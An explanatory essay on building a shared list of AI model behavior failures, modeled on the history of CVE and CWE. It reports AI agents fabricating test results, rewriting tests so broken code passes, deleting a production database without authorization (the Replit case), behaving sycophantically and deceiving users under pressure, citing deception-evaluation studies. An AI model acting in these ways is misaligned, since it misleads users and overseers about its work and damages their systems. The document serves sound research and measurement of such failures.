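# What a shared enumeration of model behavior failures would need to be useful

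## What are an enumeration, a software weakness and a model behavior failure?

An enumeration is a public list that gives each item a unique identifier and a description. Software security depends on two of them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which dates from 1999, lists particular flaws in particular products. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the recurring kinds of mistake that produce such flaws. When a hospital, a software vendor and a government agency all write "CVE-2014-0160", they mean the same flaw, and none of them needs to describe it. Some failures of AI models also have names, but researchers and developers have no shared list of them, no shared identifiers and no shared rules for telling one from another. Whether the software lists offer a workable pattern for AI models depends on what they contain and how people use them.

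### A vulnerability and the weakness behind it

CVE-2014-0160, usually called Heartbleed, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there by sending a short message along with the message's length. The other end then sends the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send a single word, state that it was thousands of characters long, and get back the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory. NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the page on Heartbleed in the US National Vulnerability Database, mentions private encryption keys among the things an attacker could read. It also gives the exact versions affected, which are those of OpenSSL 1.0.1 before 1.0.1g.

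NIST links the Heartbleed vulnerability to a weakness type, CWE-125, "Out-of-bounds Read". MITRE, the non-profit company that maintains CWE, uses this entry for any product that reads data beyond either end of the intended buffer, a stretch of memory that holds one piece of data. The definition isn't specific to a product or version, so the same mistake in a printer driver and an image viewer can have two CVE identifiers but the same CWE number. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE entry is often the root cause of many CVE records.

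A vulnerability must also let somebody harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. This means leaking secrets, changing data without permission or stopping the system from working. Security specialists therefore start with a stated test of what belongs on their list.

### Lists, taxonomies, scores and incident records

A taxonomy sorts items into classes by stated principles, and a field can have a list long before it has a taxonomy. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, the paper that proposed CVE, compared security with chemistry. Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, but Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table appeared only in 1869. In between, chemists could discuss the same element without agreeing on how to arrange all of them. Mann and Christey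 thought security was at that earlier stage, with some reason, because Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, had examined three schemes for sorting security flaws and found that a flaw could fit more than one class in each.

Even a plain list requires choosing a level of abstraction, or how broad each item is. Mann and Christey used bears as an example. Zoologists once counted the grizzly, the Kodiak and the California golden bear as separate species and now count them as one, so the length of a list of bears depends on whether its items are families, species or subspecies. CWE has entries at several levels. It also organizes them in several alternative ways, so it is an enumeration with more than one taxonomy.

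A severity score is a judgment about an item that somebody has already identified. In security, the score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which condenses a flaw's main characteristics into a number for its technical severity, according to Help Net Security's *CVSS 4.0 released, to help assess real-time threat and impact of vulnerabilities* (2023). INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's page on Heartbleed, lists a score of 5.0 ("medium") under version 2 of CVSS and 7.5 ("high") under version 3. The scores differ because the scoring rules changed between versions.

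An incident database records events. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection, an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database does not rule on every factual claim. One event can involve several failures. In July 2025, The Register covered a user's complaint that the AI agent of the coding platform Replit had fabricated data and test results to conceal failures, and had deleted a production database without authorization. *DecepEval*, a set of tests for deception (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), cites the case. An incident database would hold one record of this event. A list of failures would need at least two entries, one for the fabrication and one for the deletion, and both would also apply to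 agents that have never been in the news.

### Failures that nobody wrote

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuations more probable. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and then with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. For programming tasks, an automatic test can supply the reward instead. No programmer writes a rule at any stage for how the model should answer a user who is wrong. The model learns whatever raised its reward, including habits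 that nobody wanted. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces invented citations to training that rewarded fluent text in the shape of a citation, and most flattery to training that reinforced agreement.

Engineers fixed Heartbleed by adding a missing check to the code, but a model's code has no comparable place to fix its flattery. CWE has begun to cover AI, but its entries describe flaws in the product around the model. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses in the April 2026 edition. One of them, CWE-1426, applies to a product that uses a generative model and fails to check its outputs, which nobody can directly control. The mistake is the product developer's, and CWE has no entry for the model behavior that made the check necessary.

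A model behavior failure is a recurring pattern in what a model does that departs from what its developer or users intended. Inventing a court case in a single reply is an error, but it becomes a behavior failure if the model regularly invents cases when lawyers ask about obscure points of law.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or good judgment. For example, a model might point out the flaw in one student's proof, but praise the same proof when another student submits it and says it took a month of work.

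In specification gaming, a system scores well on the stated objective without doing what people wanted. Researchers also call this reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests and leave the program broken.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to see from outside. It occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback during its training was correct. Suppose an assistant learns to book trips and is rewarded only for booking each customer's best option, which in training is always the cheapest. After release, it meets customers who have to arrive early, and it skillfully finds them the cheapest ticket. This differs from specification gaming, where the objective itself has a gap, because the reward here was correct in every training case. Applying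 the label requires knowing something about the training, whereas a transcript of the two students' conversations is enough to raise a suspicion of sycophancy.

Behavior failures also differ from Heartbleed in that they are measured as rates. Every copy of OpenSSL 1.0.1f is missing the same check, but a model may show a failure in only some runs. Xu and colleagues found that the model Grok 4.5 behaved deceptively in 3% of their long-running tasks under neutral instructions, and in more than 99% when the instructions included some inducement to deceive. These rates mean little without the test that produced them, so the natural unit of evidence is an observation, which is a dated record that a named model version showed a failure at a measured rate under a stated test.

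### Four uses of a shared list

The software lists are worth maintaining because people use them for practical purposes, and a list of model failures should be judged by the same uses. The simplest use is linking reports of the same failure. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) describes the value of CVE as letting people or tools refer to a vulnerability and "know they are talking about the same thing". In 1999 a CVE record held only an identifier, a brief description and a reference, which was enough for this purpose. A user's complaint about a chatbot, a developer's test result and an academic paper may all concern the same pattern of behavior, but readers currently have to work that out from three descriptions that use different terms.

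A shared list also lets people compare how much different tests cover. Mann and Christey wanted to know which of MITRE's security tools could detect the most vulnerabilities, but they could not count them without a common set of items. Shi and colleagues faced the same difficulty with AI. They compared 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, for misleading output and found that all 50 test for fabrication, nine test for the omission of relevant facts, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. The result is useful, but they had to devise the categories themselves, and a team with different categories would find different gaps.

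An enumeration also helps people track whether somebody has fixed a failure. Heartbleed's record contains the number of the first repaired version, so an administrator can check a server against it. The identifier was still in use years later, in May 2022, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and set a due date three weeks away for applying the updates. A developer's claim that a new model is less sycophantic is harder to check, because "less sycophantic" does not specify which behavior improved or on which test.

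The last use is letting research results accumulate. Haider (2026), in *A Taxonomy of LLM Failure Modes Under Pressured Interaction*, argues that results can't accumulate without a shared vocabulary, because two papers that both report a deceptive model may describe different phenomena with different causes and remedies. Haider is proposing a taxonomy, so the argument calls for some caution, but two recent papers support it.

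### Two papers on "deception"

Xu and colleagues define deception as an agent misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of its objective. They built 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a second version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict between aims. The agent receives the relevant facts in both. In a typical case, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent tells the user that it has downloaded the file. Another AI model reads the record of the agent's actions and labels it deceptive or not. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed with the pooled judgment of human volunteers 97% of the time. Across nine models, the average rate of deception in the second version was 87% in long-running tasks, 51% in tasks with tools and 37% in programming.

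Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, look at the listener instead. In one of their four tasks a model plays the seller of a house and another plays a buyer. The house has a set of features, each either present or absent, and a model estimates the buyer's beliefs about them before and after the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

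(distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth beforehand) ÷ number of the seller's utterances,

where the distance is the sum of the gaps between belief and fact over all the features. Say the house has no garage, and the buyer starts out thinking a garage 50% likely and ends, after four remarks from the seller, at 90%. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, so the garage adds 0.4 ÷ 4, or 0.1, to the score before any rescaling. The seller's motives do not enter into it. A seller who describes a garage by honest mistake scores the same as a liar. Abdulhai and colleagues report deception in about 26% of dialogue turns when nothing in the prompt asks for it.

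The 26% from 2025 and the 87% from 2026 don't show that models became more than three times as deceptive in a year, because the models, the tasks and the definition of deception all differ. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, an agent that games its programming tests can count as deceptive. Other researchers would call this specification gaming, and belief misalignment can measure it only if there is a listener to mislead. The choice of measure matters even within one set of conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues also had a model count the deceptive utterances. By that count, a bargaining game was the most deceptive of the four tasks, at 0.40, and a charity appeal scored only 0.17. By belief misalignment, the charity appeal scored highest, at 0.51, and the bargaining game lowest, at 0.36. The scores vary a good deal between conversations, so the exact order is uncertain, but human raters'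 judgments tracked belief misalignment more closely than the count.

A third paper, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025), treats deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and looks for it in contradictions between a model's answers. In its opening example, a model names Intel as the developer of the first commercial microprocessor, then switches to AMD when the user professes loyalty to AMD. This is sycophancy by the definition given above, and it may not even be a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) demonstrates that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be answering honestly both times.

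Shi and colleagues define deception most broadly, as outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whatever process produces them. Wu and colleagues use the word only for inconsistency and class a consistent falsehood as hallucination. A made-up citation that a model repeats whenever asked is therefore deception under the first definition and hallucination under the second.

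## How did software security come to share one list of vulnerabilities?

In 1998 a single software flaw could have a dozen names. The program phf, an online phone book that ran on web servers, let outsiders execute commands on the server. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists what twelve organizations called this flaw. Cisco called it "HTTP–cgi-phf", Purdue University called it "http_escshellcmd", and the mailing list Bugtraq called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Readers had to compare the descriptions to find out that these were the same flaw.

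MITRE ran into the problem while protecting its own network with products from several companies, mainly vulnerability scanners, which probe computers for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of an attack. Its security staff wanted to combine the results in one database, so that when a scanner found a flaw on a machine they could look up everything known about it. They also wanted to know which product found the most flaws. According to a set of MITRE slides (2015), the idea for a solution came in 1998 from a *Scientific American* article about the periodic table. David Mann and Steven Christey presented the idea at a Purdue workshop in January 1999.

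### Four obstacles to combining security tools

Mann and Christey took most of their examples from the Network File System (NFS), which lets one computer use files on another. A computer requests a file by presenting a "file handle", and in 1991 it became known that attackers could guess valid handles and access files without permission. X-Force, the database of Internet Security Systems, listed this flaw as "nfs-guess". The CyberCop scanner, a competing product, listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes security warnings, had covered it together with other flaws in an advisory on "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". These inconsistent names were one obstacle to combining the tools.

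The sources also divided the same subject differently. CyberCop's documentation listed 13 probes for NFS problems and cited the same 6 CERT advisories for each. A search for NFS produced 20 entries in X-Force and only 4 in the INFILSEC database. Nobody could tell from these numbers how many NFS vulnerabilities existed. X-Force might have covered five times as many flaws as INFILSEC, or it might have split the same flaws into more entries.

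Database makers also had different ideas of what a vulnerability was. A scanner company sees a vulnerability as something to probe for, and an intrusion detection company sees it as the pattern of an attack. An academic might classify it by the programming fault behind it, and a company's security staff care about the risk to their own machines. These views also change over time, so a database designed to accommodate all of them would soon need rebuilding.

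The last obstacle was the amount of work. To exchange information, somebody had to match the entries of each pair of databases by hand and keep the matches up to date.

### A name, a description and nothing else

Mann and Christey proposed a public list with two fields. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) set out the requirements. The list should cover all publicly known vulnerabilities, distinguish each from the rest, give each a unique standard name, favor no single view of what a vulnerability is, and be free for anyone to copy. One sample entry in the paper has the name CVE-1999-0003 and the description "Execute commands as root via buffer overflow in ToolTalk database server". An expert can identify the flaw from this entry, but an administrator has to look elsewhere to find out how to fix it.

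More fields would have been useful, but organizations would have had to agree on each one. Mann and Christey had learned how hard that was by trying to record which operating systems each vulnerability affected. Listing every version with every combination of patches was impractical because nobody had tested the flaws that thoroughly, and MITRE did not know exactly what all its own computers were running. Using four categories (Unix, Microsoft, Macintosh and Other) was practical but crude. They gave up on precise records for the time being, and they doubted that a whole industry would agree on a question that MITRE could not settle internally. A list of only names and descriptions would let each organization keep its own fields and its own definition of a vulnerability. Mann and Christey called such a list a "logical bridge" between databases.

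They postponed classification for similar reasons. A plain list of chemical elements came eight decades before the periodic table, and they took this as a precedent for waiting. They also suggested that the list had helped to produce the table, because chemists who shared names could share results. This one episode can't establish that lists lead to good taxonomies, but it does show that a list can be useful without a taxonomy. From zoologists' merging of bear species, they learned to expect mistakes in the first set of names and to make corrections only as fast as users would accept them.

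In *The nomenclature process in other fields* (1999), a message to the board that reviewed the list, Eugene Spafford, a Purdue researcher who joined that board, wrote that nobody had identified the underlying structure an unambiguous taxonomy would require. He called an enumeration "about the best we can hope for" without more research.

Mann and Christey wanted entries narrower than "buffer overflow", a kind of mistake found in countless programs, but broader than each individual fault in each piece of software. Most scanners and intrusion detection systems already had entries for things like phf and NFS file handle guessing, so Mann and Christey adopted the level of abstraction these products shared rather than deriving one from a principle. CVE benefited from this rough agreement, which researchers who study deception in AI models do not have yet.

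### The saving from a shared list

Let a mapping be a table that matches the entries of one database with those of another. If there are n databases, each has n − 1 others to match. Multiplying gives n(n − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of mappings is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

With a shared list, each database needs only one mapping, to the list. Ten databases would need 10 mappings, compared with 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 if each pair were mapped directly. Adding an eleventh database would require one new mapping with the list and ten without it. The twelve organizations with their own names for the phf flaw would need 12 mappings with the list and 66 without it.

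A shared list reduces the number of mappings only when there are at least four databases. Three databases need three mappings with or without the list, and with two the list adds work. The argument for a shared list therefore depends on how many organizations want to combine their data. Mann and Christey also expected each mapping to be easier to write, which the formula leaves out, because the writer has to understand both sides of a mapping and with a shared list one side is always the same.

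### Entries that match only in part

Mann and Christey did not expect databases to match the list entry for entry, so they defined three relations:

- A *equals* B if both refer to the same vulnerability.
- A *subsumes* B if A includes B and other vulnerabilities as well.
- A *intersects* B if they share some characteristics but not all.

X-Force's entry 77, for example, covers exactly the same flaw as the list's entry for NFS file handle guessing. The CERT advisory covers that flaw and others.

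"Equals" and "subsumes" can be chained. From the two facts just given, a program can infer that the CERT advisory subsumes X-Force's entry 77, even if nobody has compared the two. "Intersects" cannot be chained. Suppose an advisory covers flaws 1 and 2, an entry in the shared list covers flaws 2 and 3, and a scanner's check covers flaws 3 and 4. The advisory intersects the entry and the entry intersects the check, but the advisory and the check share no flaws.

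Matching checks through a shared list can also lose precision. Suppose two scanners each have two separate checks where the list has a single broad entry. All four checks map to that entry, so the list can't show which check in one scanner corresponds to which in the other, as a direct mapping could. Mann and Christey accepted this because hardly anyone maintained direct mappings. They also hoped companies would build the list's entries into their own databases, which would make mismatches rarer.

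The same relations offered a way to measure a list's quality. A good list should have many "equals" relations with an existing database and few "intersects" relations. The number of "subsumes" relations in each direction shows whether the list is broader or narrower than the database, and database entries with no match may point to gaps in the list. Mann and Christey illustrated the relations with only four NFS flaws. CyberCop and X-Force had an equal entry for each, while the CERT advisories had an equal entry for one, subsumed two and omitted one.

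A more serious trial followed within months. MITRE compiled a draft list from public sources, security tools and a hacker site, reached 663 vulnerabilities by April 28, 1999, and mapped several sources to it. Baker and colleagues published these results:

| Source | Entries matched to the draft | Entries not matched | Distinct draft entries covered | Share of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 240 | 100 | 197 | 30% |
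| Tool 2 | 280 | 40 | 270 | 41% |
| CERT advisories | 104 | 93 | 90 | 14% |
| Hacker site | 47 | 26 | 43 | 7% |

Tool 1 had more entries than Tool 2 (340 against 320) but covered 73 fewer of the vulnerabilities in the draft, so a buyer who only counted entries would have preferred the tool with less coverage. As a customer, MITRE had wanted to compare coverage but had been unable to. The unmatched entries call for some caution, because they include almost half of those from CERT. An unmatched entry may be a gap in the draft, or it may not describe a vulnerability at all.

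### From the draft to a public list

The proposal drew "considerable interest from the audience" at Purdue, according to a workshop report quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006). MITRE then formed an editorial board, which first met in May 1999. Christey moderated, and the members discussed and voted on entries, mostly by email. They could accept an entry, reject it, ask for changes or register no opinion.

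The board could not agree on what a vulnerability was. The finger service, for example, gives out information about a computer's users to anyone who asks. Some organizations ran it without concern, while others considered it a severe breach of policy. The board added a second category for such cases, the "exposure", which is a condition that is not itself a vulnerability but could help an attacker reach one. The E in CVE, which had stood for "Enumeration" in Mann and Christey's paper, came to stand for "Exposures". The members were still working on their definition of a vulnerability in September 1999, but they agreed on most individual cases, and that was enough to open the list to the public that month with 321 entries.

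Making the list consistent took longer. MITRE wrote rules, called content decisions, for whether a problem belonged on the list and how many entries it should get. Under one rule, flaws of the same type in the same version of a program share an entry. Flaws of different types get separate entries, and so do two flaws of the same type if one appears in a version that lacks the other. Martin and colleagues report that this rule and a companion rule went through many revisions over a year and a half. The version that lasted depended less on how much anyone knew about a flaw. They concede that it is not academically ideal, but different analysts could apply it and get the same result, and new details were less likely to force them to split or merge old entries.

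Old records were harder to add to the list. In the summer of 2000, ten organizations gave MITRE copies of their databases, which held about 8,400 records. MITRE eliminated 2,500 that were duplicates or did not fit its definition. Another 3,900, nearly half of the total, were too vague or lacked the references needed to establish which flaw they described, even though professionals had compiled them for their own use. MITRE had to go back to the source for more information on these. It set aside another 1,100 records for further study, many of them about insecure settings, which can be described at several levels of abstraction. The remaining 900 became 563 candidates for the list.

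The scope of the list was also under debate. In 2002, MITRE considered leaving out flaws in online services such as web-based email, because the provider can fix them once on its own server and customers don't have to do anything. Most people use AI models as online services too, so a list of model failures that followed this reasoning would leave out many of the failures it was meant to cover.

### "Wait and see"

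Some security specialists thought the launch was overblown. In *Boosting Cyber-Defense*, Aleph One (1999) ridiculed the press announcement, although he was taking part in CVE himself. He explained that the list was just a set of identifiers for matching databases and tools, which would allow a "somewhat meaningful" comparison between two scanners.

A longer argument took place in October 1999 on Firewall Wizards, a mailing list for security professionals, in a thread titled *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*. Marcus Ranum, the chief executive of the intrusion detection company Network Flight Recorder, agreed that common terms would help, but pointed out that people can understand an alert reading "NFS mountd buffer overrun" and not one reading "CVE-1999-0002". He also asked what a company should do if it could detect something its competitors didn't know about, since requesting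 an identifier would reveal it. His product had more than 500 alerts he would have to add to CVE. He did not plan to rewrite them "unless there's a huge demand for it", and he expected other companies to "wait and see" too.

The complaint about readability was easy to address by printing the name and the number together, as Ranum himself suggested. The worry about secrets came from the business of selling security tools, so a better-designed list would not have removed it.

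Bill Royds (1999), writing from a Canadian government address, pointed out that the board had no users on it. He wanted system administrators and corporate security staff to have a say. His criticism still applied in mid-2001. Martin's *Developing on the Net, Dealing with Software Vulnerabilities* sorts the board's members at that time into eight areas of expertise, none of them for customers. The largest group was 11 makers of security tools.

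Ted Doty (1999) of ISS wrote that his company would keep its own database because CVE did not record operating systems and did not support some of the ways customers liked to sort checks, such as by risk. He still thought a common tag was worth having, and ISS was already making its scanner searchable by CVE name. Anton Aylward (1999), a consultant, replied that users have two kinds of question that CVE alone cannot answer. Some want to know which flaws matter for the system they run, and others want to know which flaws resemble each other and why.

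Later that day Aylward suggested calling CVE a concordance. He owned a book from his time at a seminary that cross-referenced words across different versions of the Bible, and CVE seemed to do the same for security databases. Adam Shostack (1999), a board member, was delighted with the word, though Baker and colleagues had already used it in their September paper. It's a good description because CVE, like a concordance, was of little use without the work it cross-referenced, in this case databases that other people had built.

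### Why companies adopted the names

By May 2001 Ranum had changed his position. Taylor (2001), in *A common language for security vulnerabilities*, quotes him as saying it was "critical" for intrusion detection products to report in a common language, and lists his company's product among those with CVE names. The list had grown to 1,510 names by then, which weakened his objection about coverage. There was also demand by then, and Taylor told readers comparing scanners to ask "How many CVEs does the tool cover?" Because the two changes happened together, it is unclear from his case which mattered more.

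MITRE had made it easy for companies to join. The CVE Program counted a product as "CVE-compatible" if customers could look things up by CVE name, the output included CVE names, the company made a good-faith effort to keep its mapping accurate, and the documentation explained all this. Companies could keep their own names and databases. A company that filled in a short declaration also got a listing on the CVE website, with an endorsement quote if it wanted one. Martin and colleagues count 15 products that were compatible or working toward it in October 1999, more than 50 in July 2001 and 81 in May 2002. These figures are based on the companies' declarations, and MITRE did not begin testing a formal evaluation until February 2002. They are good evidence that companies wanted to be associated with CVE, but little evidence of how accurate the mappings were.

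MITRE also avoided competing with the companies whose help it needed. Users kept asking it to add risk levels and information about fixes, which would have made the list more useful to administrators. MITRE declined, partly because of the extra work and partly because a fuller list would have competed with commercial databases. The additions might have lost MITRE the support of the toolmakers on its board. Some of these toolmakers were direct rivals of each other, but they had staffed the CVE booth together at a conference in 1999.

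In 2000 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published a list of the ten most critical internet threats and attached 68 CVE names to it, so its general advice came with specific vulnerabilities to look up. Software vendors adopted the names more slowly. In his 2001 article, Martin noted that CVE names were still scarce in vendors' announcements and on their download sites for fixes.

### Government guidance and purchasing

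In September 2002 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme* (Mell and Grance, 2002), which recommended that federal agencies give "substantial consideration" to CVE-compatible products, check their systems for the vulnerabilities on the list, and use CVE names in their reports. An agency that received a faulty patch, for example, could use the CVE name to tell the supplier which vulnerability was still present. The advice did not require agencies to buy compatible products, and it told them to put functions, cost and performance first.

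Dozens of products were using or adopting the names before this advice came out, so it can't have started the process. The government had been involved for longer, though. Several agencies paid for CVE in its early years, and their senior officials sat on a council that promoted its use and worked to secure its funding. Companies that sold to the government had reason to expect official support.

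Purchasing rules put more pressure on suppliers to use CVE names, because a supplier that ignored the names could lose a contract. The Defense Department's standard for managing vulnerabilities, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *VIVM-1 Vulnerability Management*, gives preference to certain tools "for improved interoperability". Martin (2005), in *Transformational Vulnerability Management Through Standards*, cites this February 2003 standard in connection with the department's adoption of CVE. He also reports that the department-wide licenses for tools that find and repair vulnerabilities required conformity with CVE, as did an Air Force agreement with Microsoft.

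### A fuller database and earlier names

The National Vulnerability Database supplied much of what MITRE had left out. NIST opened it in August 2005 with almost 12,000 vulnerabilities, which users could search by type of flaw, severity, vendor, product and version (NIST, 2005). eWeek's *NIST Database Tracks Software Weaknesses* reports that it copied new data from the CVE list every five minutes. It did not introduce a competing set of names. Route Fifty's *National Vulnerability Database updated, upgraded* (2008) reports that NIST's computer scientists started building the database on their own when the funding was late, and that money from the Department of Homeland Security arrived in time to pay analysts to keep it up to date.

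Route Fifty's *NIST relaunches database of IT vulnerabilities* (2005) reports that the database received more than 500,000 hits in its first weeks, with about a fifth of visitors coming from government and military addresses. Users could now find the flaws in a particular product, which was the first of Aylward's two questions, and CVE's own entries had stayed short. Answering the second question, which flaws resemble each other, required a list of weakness types, which CWE later provided.

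At first, MITRE mostly collected reports that others had already published and worked out which ones described the same flaw. Later, it gave blocks of unused numbers to numbering authorities, which were usually large software companies or neutral go-betweens. An authority could assign a number to a new flaw before announcing it, without telling MITRE any details. The announcement included the number, so everyone who wrote about the flaw afterwards could use it, and nobody had to reconcile a dozen names.

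Martin and colleagues explain that an authority had to follow MITRE's rules on splitting and merging entries even where its own practice differed. It also had to assign numbers to flaws it considered too minor for an announcement of its own, and it was not supposed to use its early access to numbers to gain an advantage over competitors.

In April 2008, *Congratulations to the CVE team!* (Shostack + Friends Blog) marked the list's 30,000th identifier. The CVE Program says MITRE assigned virtually all identifiers until 2016, when the program had just 24 numbering authorities, according to its yearly figures.

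## How are software weaknesses sorted into types, and how broad should a type be?

A CVE name identifies a flaw but doesn't show which other flaws resemble it. Researchers had worked on that question since the 1970s, when two American projects studied operating systems. Protection Analysis investigated errors in how these systems protected data, and RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems) sought ways to make existing systems safer. In the 1990s Carl Landwehr and colleagues collected flaws from several operating systems and classified each by its genesis (for example, whether someone introduced it on purpose), when it entered the system, and where it was in the code.

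*Computer Vulnerability Analysis* (Krsul 1997), a thesis proposal at Purdue, describes these efforts and a scheme that Taimur Aslam had developed there. Aslam separated coding faults, caused by errors in logic, requirements or design, from emergent faults, caused by bad installation or administration of software that works as specified. Krsul hoped that classification would reveal patterns. The mail program sendmail, the finger service and the Netscape browser had all had the same kind of buffer error, which he took as a sign that programmers were not learning from each other's mistakes.

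### One flaw in several classes

Bishop and Bailey held schemes for classifying security flaws to the standard of biology, where two animals of the same species always end up in the same groups, from kingdom down to genus. They wanted the same consistency for flaws, partly so that people could count the known flaws in each class and decide where to concentrate their efforts. In the three schemes they examined, Protection Analysis, RISOS and Aslam's, a flaw could fit several classes.

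A flaw in xterm, a program that gives Unix users a window for typing commands, illustrates the difficulty. Xterm ran as root, the account with power over every file, and Krsul describes how a user could trick it into handing over someone else's file. Suppose xterm asks for a file name, checks that the user is entitled to the file, and then makes the user its owner. Between the check and the change of ownership, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) to the system's password file. Xterm follows the link and makes the user the owner of the password file.

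The programmer of xterm would probably call this a timing mistake, because the result of the check was out of date when the program acted on it. An operating system designer might say the system should offer a single operation that checks and changes a file, so that nothing can happen in between. An administrator might blame the directory's permissions, which let the attacker swap files there. In Aslam's terms, the programmer has described a coding fault and the administrator an emergent one. In Landwehr's terms, the programmer would locate the flaw in xterm and the designer in the operating system.

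How a weakness is classified also depends on the level at which it is described. Someone who goes through xterm instruction by instruction sees two steps that another program can interrupt, while someone who considers only what xterm does for its users sees a failure of authorization, because it gave a file to a person with no right to it. All these descriptions are correct, so more careful analysis would not remove the disagreement. Two teams could start with the same reports, count different numbers of timing errors, and recommend different training for programmers.

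Bishop later stopped assigning each flaw as a whole to a single class. Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, breaks vulnerabilities into small "primitive conditions", hypothesizing that preventing the conditions prevents the vulnerabilities, including undiscovered ones. For xterm, the conditions might include that an attacker can replace the file and that the program will follow a link. Engle, Whalen and colleagues (2006), in *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification*, a report Bishop co-wrote, arrange such conditions in trees and allow a vulnerability, unlike a specimen in biology, to belong to several classes.

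### From CVE entries to weakness types

MITRE started with real flaws instead of a scheme. Its CVE team had sorted the flaws into rough groups for its own use, but the groups were too broad for companies that sold tools for finding mistakes in code. For example, buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer, were one category, but they have many variants, and anyone assessing code has to find all of them (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007).

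In 2005 MITRE revised the groups for a NIST project on measuring such tools, producing PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers. The March 2006 draft of *PLOVER* (Christey, 2006) sorts more than 1,400 flaws from the CVE list into 290 types, or about five per type. According to MITRE's *History*, the first edition of CWE, later in 2006, included PLOVER and material from several other taxonomies.

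Working with real cases showed how loosely security specialists used their terms. Christey points out that "buffer overflow" can mean the programmer's mistake, the attacker's oversized input or the damage that follows. Several different mistakes can cause an overflow, such as miscounting by one or mishandling a negative number. An oversized input may also crash a program for some other reason, and someone may still report the crash as an overflow. "Leak" can mean that a program reveals information, fails to release memory it has finished with, or hands a trusted resource to somebody untrusted. "Denial of service" describes only a result, which almost any kind of mistake can produce.

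Many reports also described only the first visible symptom. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put code on a web page that other people view, and SQL injection lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Suppose a tester types a script into a web form. The database can't parse it and returns an error message that quotes the input, so the script ends up on the page. The tester reports cross-site scripting, although the more serious mistake is that text from the form reached the database as part of a command. Christey strongly suspected that many reports of cross-site scripting were cases like this, but he had no count, and the reports often lacked the details needed to check.

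### Four levels

A weakness type in CWE can be broad or narrow, as long as its entry is labeled with its level. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes the levels using five dimensions: behavior (what the product does), property (a characteristic that matters for security, such as being under outside control), technology, language, and resource (what the product acts on, such as a file or memory).

- A *Pillar* is a mistake that nobody can describe any more abstractly.
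- A *Class* typically specifies one or two of behavior, property and resource, and usually applies to any language or technology.
- A *Base* typically specifies two or three of the five dimensions, in enough detail for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention.
- A *Variant* typically specifies three to five and belongs to a certain type of product, often with a particular language or technology.

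For example, "Use of Externally-Controlled Format String" is a Base. It specifies a behavior (use), a resource (a format string, which is a template for printing text) and a property (external control). An entry with three dimensions could also be a Variant, because the two ranges overlap at three. A more useful test of a Base than counting dimensions is whether a reader could work out from the description how to find and prevent the mistake.

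The weakness behind the xterm trick belongs to a family with entries at all four levels:

| Level | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | The product mishandles a resource of any kind |
| Class | CWE-706, Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference | A name leads the product to the wrong resource |
| Base | CWE-59, Improper Link Resolution Before File Access | The resource is a file, and a link leads the product astray |
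| Variant | CWE-64, Windows Shortcut Following (.LNK) | The link is a Windows shortcut |

A programmer who is told only that a product has a CWE-664 weakness doesn't know where to look. With CWE-59, the programmer can search for every place where the product opens a file by name and make it refuse unexpected links. CWE-64 adds a particular kind of link to test for. Sometimes the definitions at adjacent levels are nearly the same. MITRE defines CWE-77, a Class, as building a command from outside input without neutralizing characters that could change its meaning. CWE-78, the Base below it, covers only operating system commands.

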